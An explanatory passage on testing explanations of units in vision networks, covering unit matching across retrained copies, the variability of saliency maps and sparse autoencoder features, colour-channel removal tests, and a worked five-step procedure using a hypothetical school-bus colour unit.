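Unit numbers don't carry over from one trained copy of a network to another either. Swapping two units along with all their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so unit 57 in one copy has no special connection with unit 57 in another, and researchers have to match units by how they respond. Dravid and colleagues found that only some units have a clear partner in a separately trained model, and explanations of those units seem more likely to apply to other copies.

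*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) found that heat maps also differed considerably between two independently trained copies of InceptionV3, whichever method produced them. This could mean that the copies relied on different parts of the image or that the methods were unstable.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts find partly different features, and that many features found by only one autoencoder are still easy to interpret. A researcher should therefore check how much two autoencoders trained on a single network differ before attributing a difference in features to the networks.

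### Why colour channels are an easier case

Most of these difficulties don't arise if the question is only which colour channels a classifier uses. Researchers know in advance what the three channels are and can change one exactly, without first discovering or naming a feature. De and Pedersen could therefore run the same channel-removal tests on 39 networks. Unfamiliar colour casts complicate the results, but researchers can see directly from the output whether the change affected the answer.

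Many features inside vision models are also interpretable. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that autoencoder features were meaningful, helped models handle unfamiliar kinds of images, and could steer what an image generator produced. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) cites several studies that found understandable directions in CLIP's image network. The results with random baselines come mainly from language models and don't refute these findings, but they give vision researchers a reason to run the same comparison.

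A description of a unit can predict a network's errors even if it only approximates what the unit computes. Alsallakh and colleagues describe a strawberry unit as responding to red, which fits the network's errors on unripe and greyscale fruit but doesn't establish that the unit caused them. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly notes that the images that activate a feature most strongly can look coherent even if the feature has no effect on the model's behaviour.

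### A procedure for testing an explanation

Suppose a researcher thinks that a unit computes red plus green minus blue and that the network uses it to recognise school buses.

1. **State the hypothesis.** It should predict what will happen for specific colours, including some that are rare among the top images. Here it predicts 340 for mustard and 255 for white.
2. **Alter one channel.** Raising the blue value of a mustard bus by 70 gives (200, 180, 110), and the unit's activation should fall from 340 to 270. To test the whole network's reliance on red and green, remove each alone and then both together, in case one serves as a backup for the other.
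3. **Include a control alteration.** This should be about as large but have no effect if the hypothesis is right. Raising red by 50 and lowering green by 50 gives the orange (250, 130, 40), for which the unit should still output 340. If its activation falls here too, it may be reacting to any unusual bus colour.
4. **Repeat the test on retrained copies.** Use several random seeds, match the units by their responses, and report how many copies behave as predicted.
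5. **Check the final output.** Show the network the original bus, but set the unit to the activation it had for the altered one. If the "school bus" score stays the same, the test gives no evidence that the network needs that unit. Other units may provide the same information, so it is worth changing those with similar responses together.
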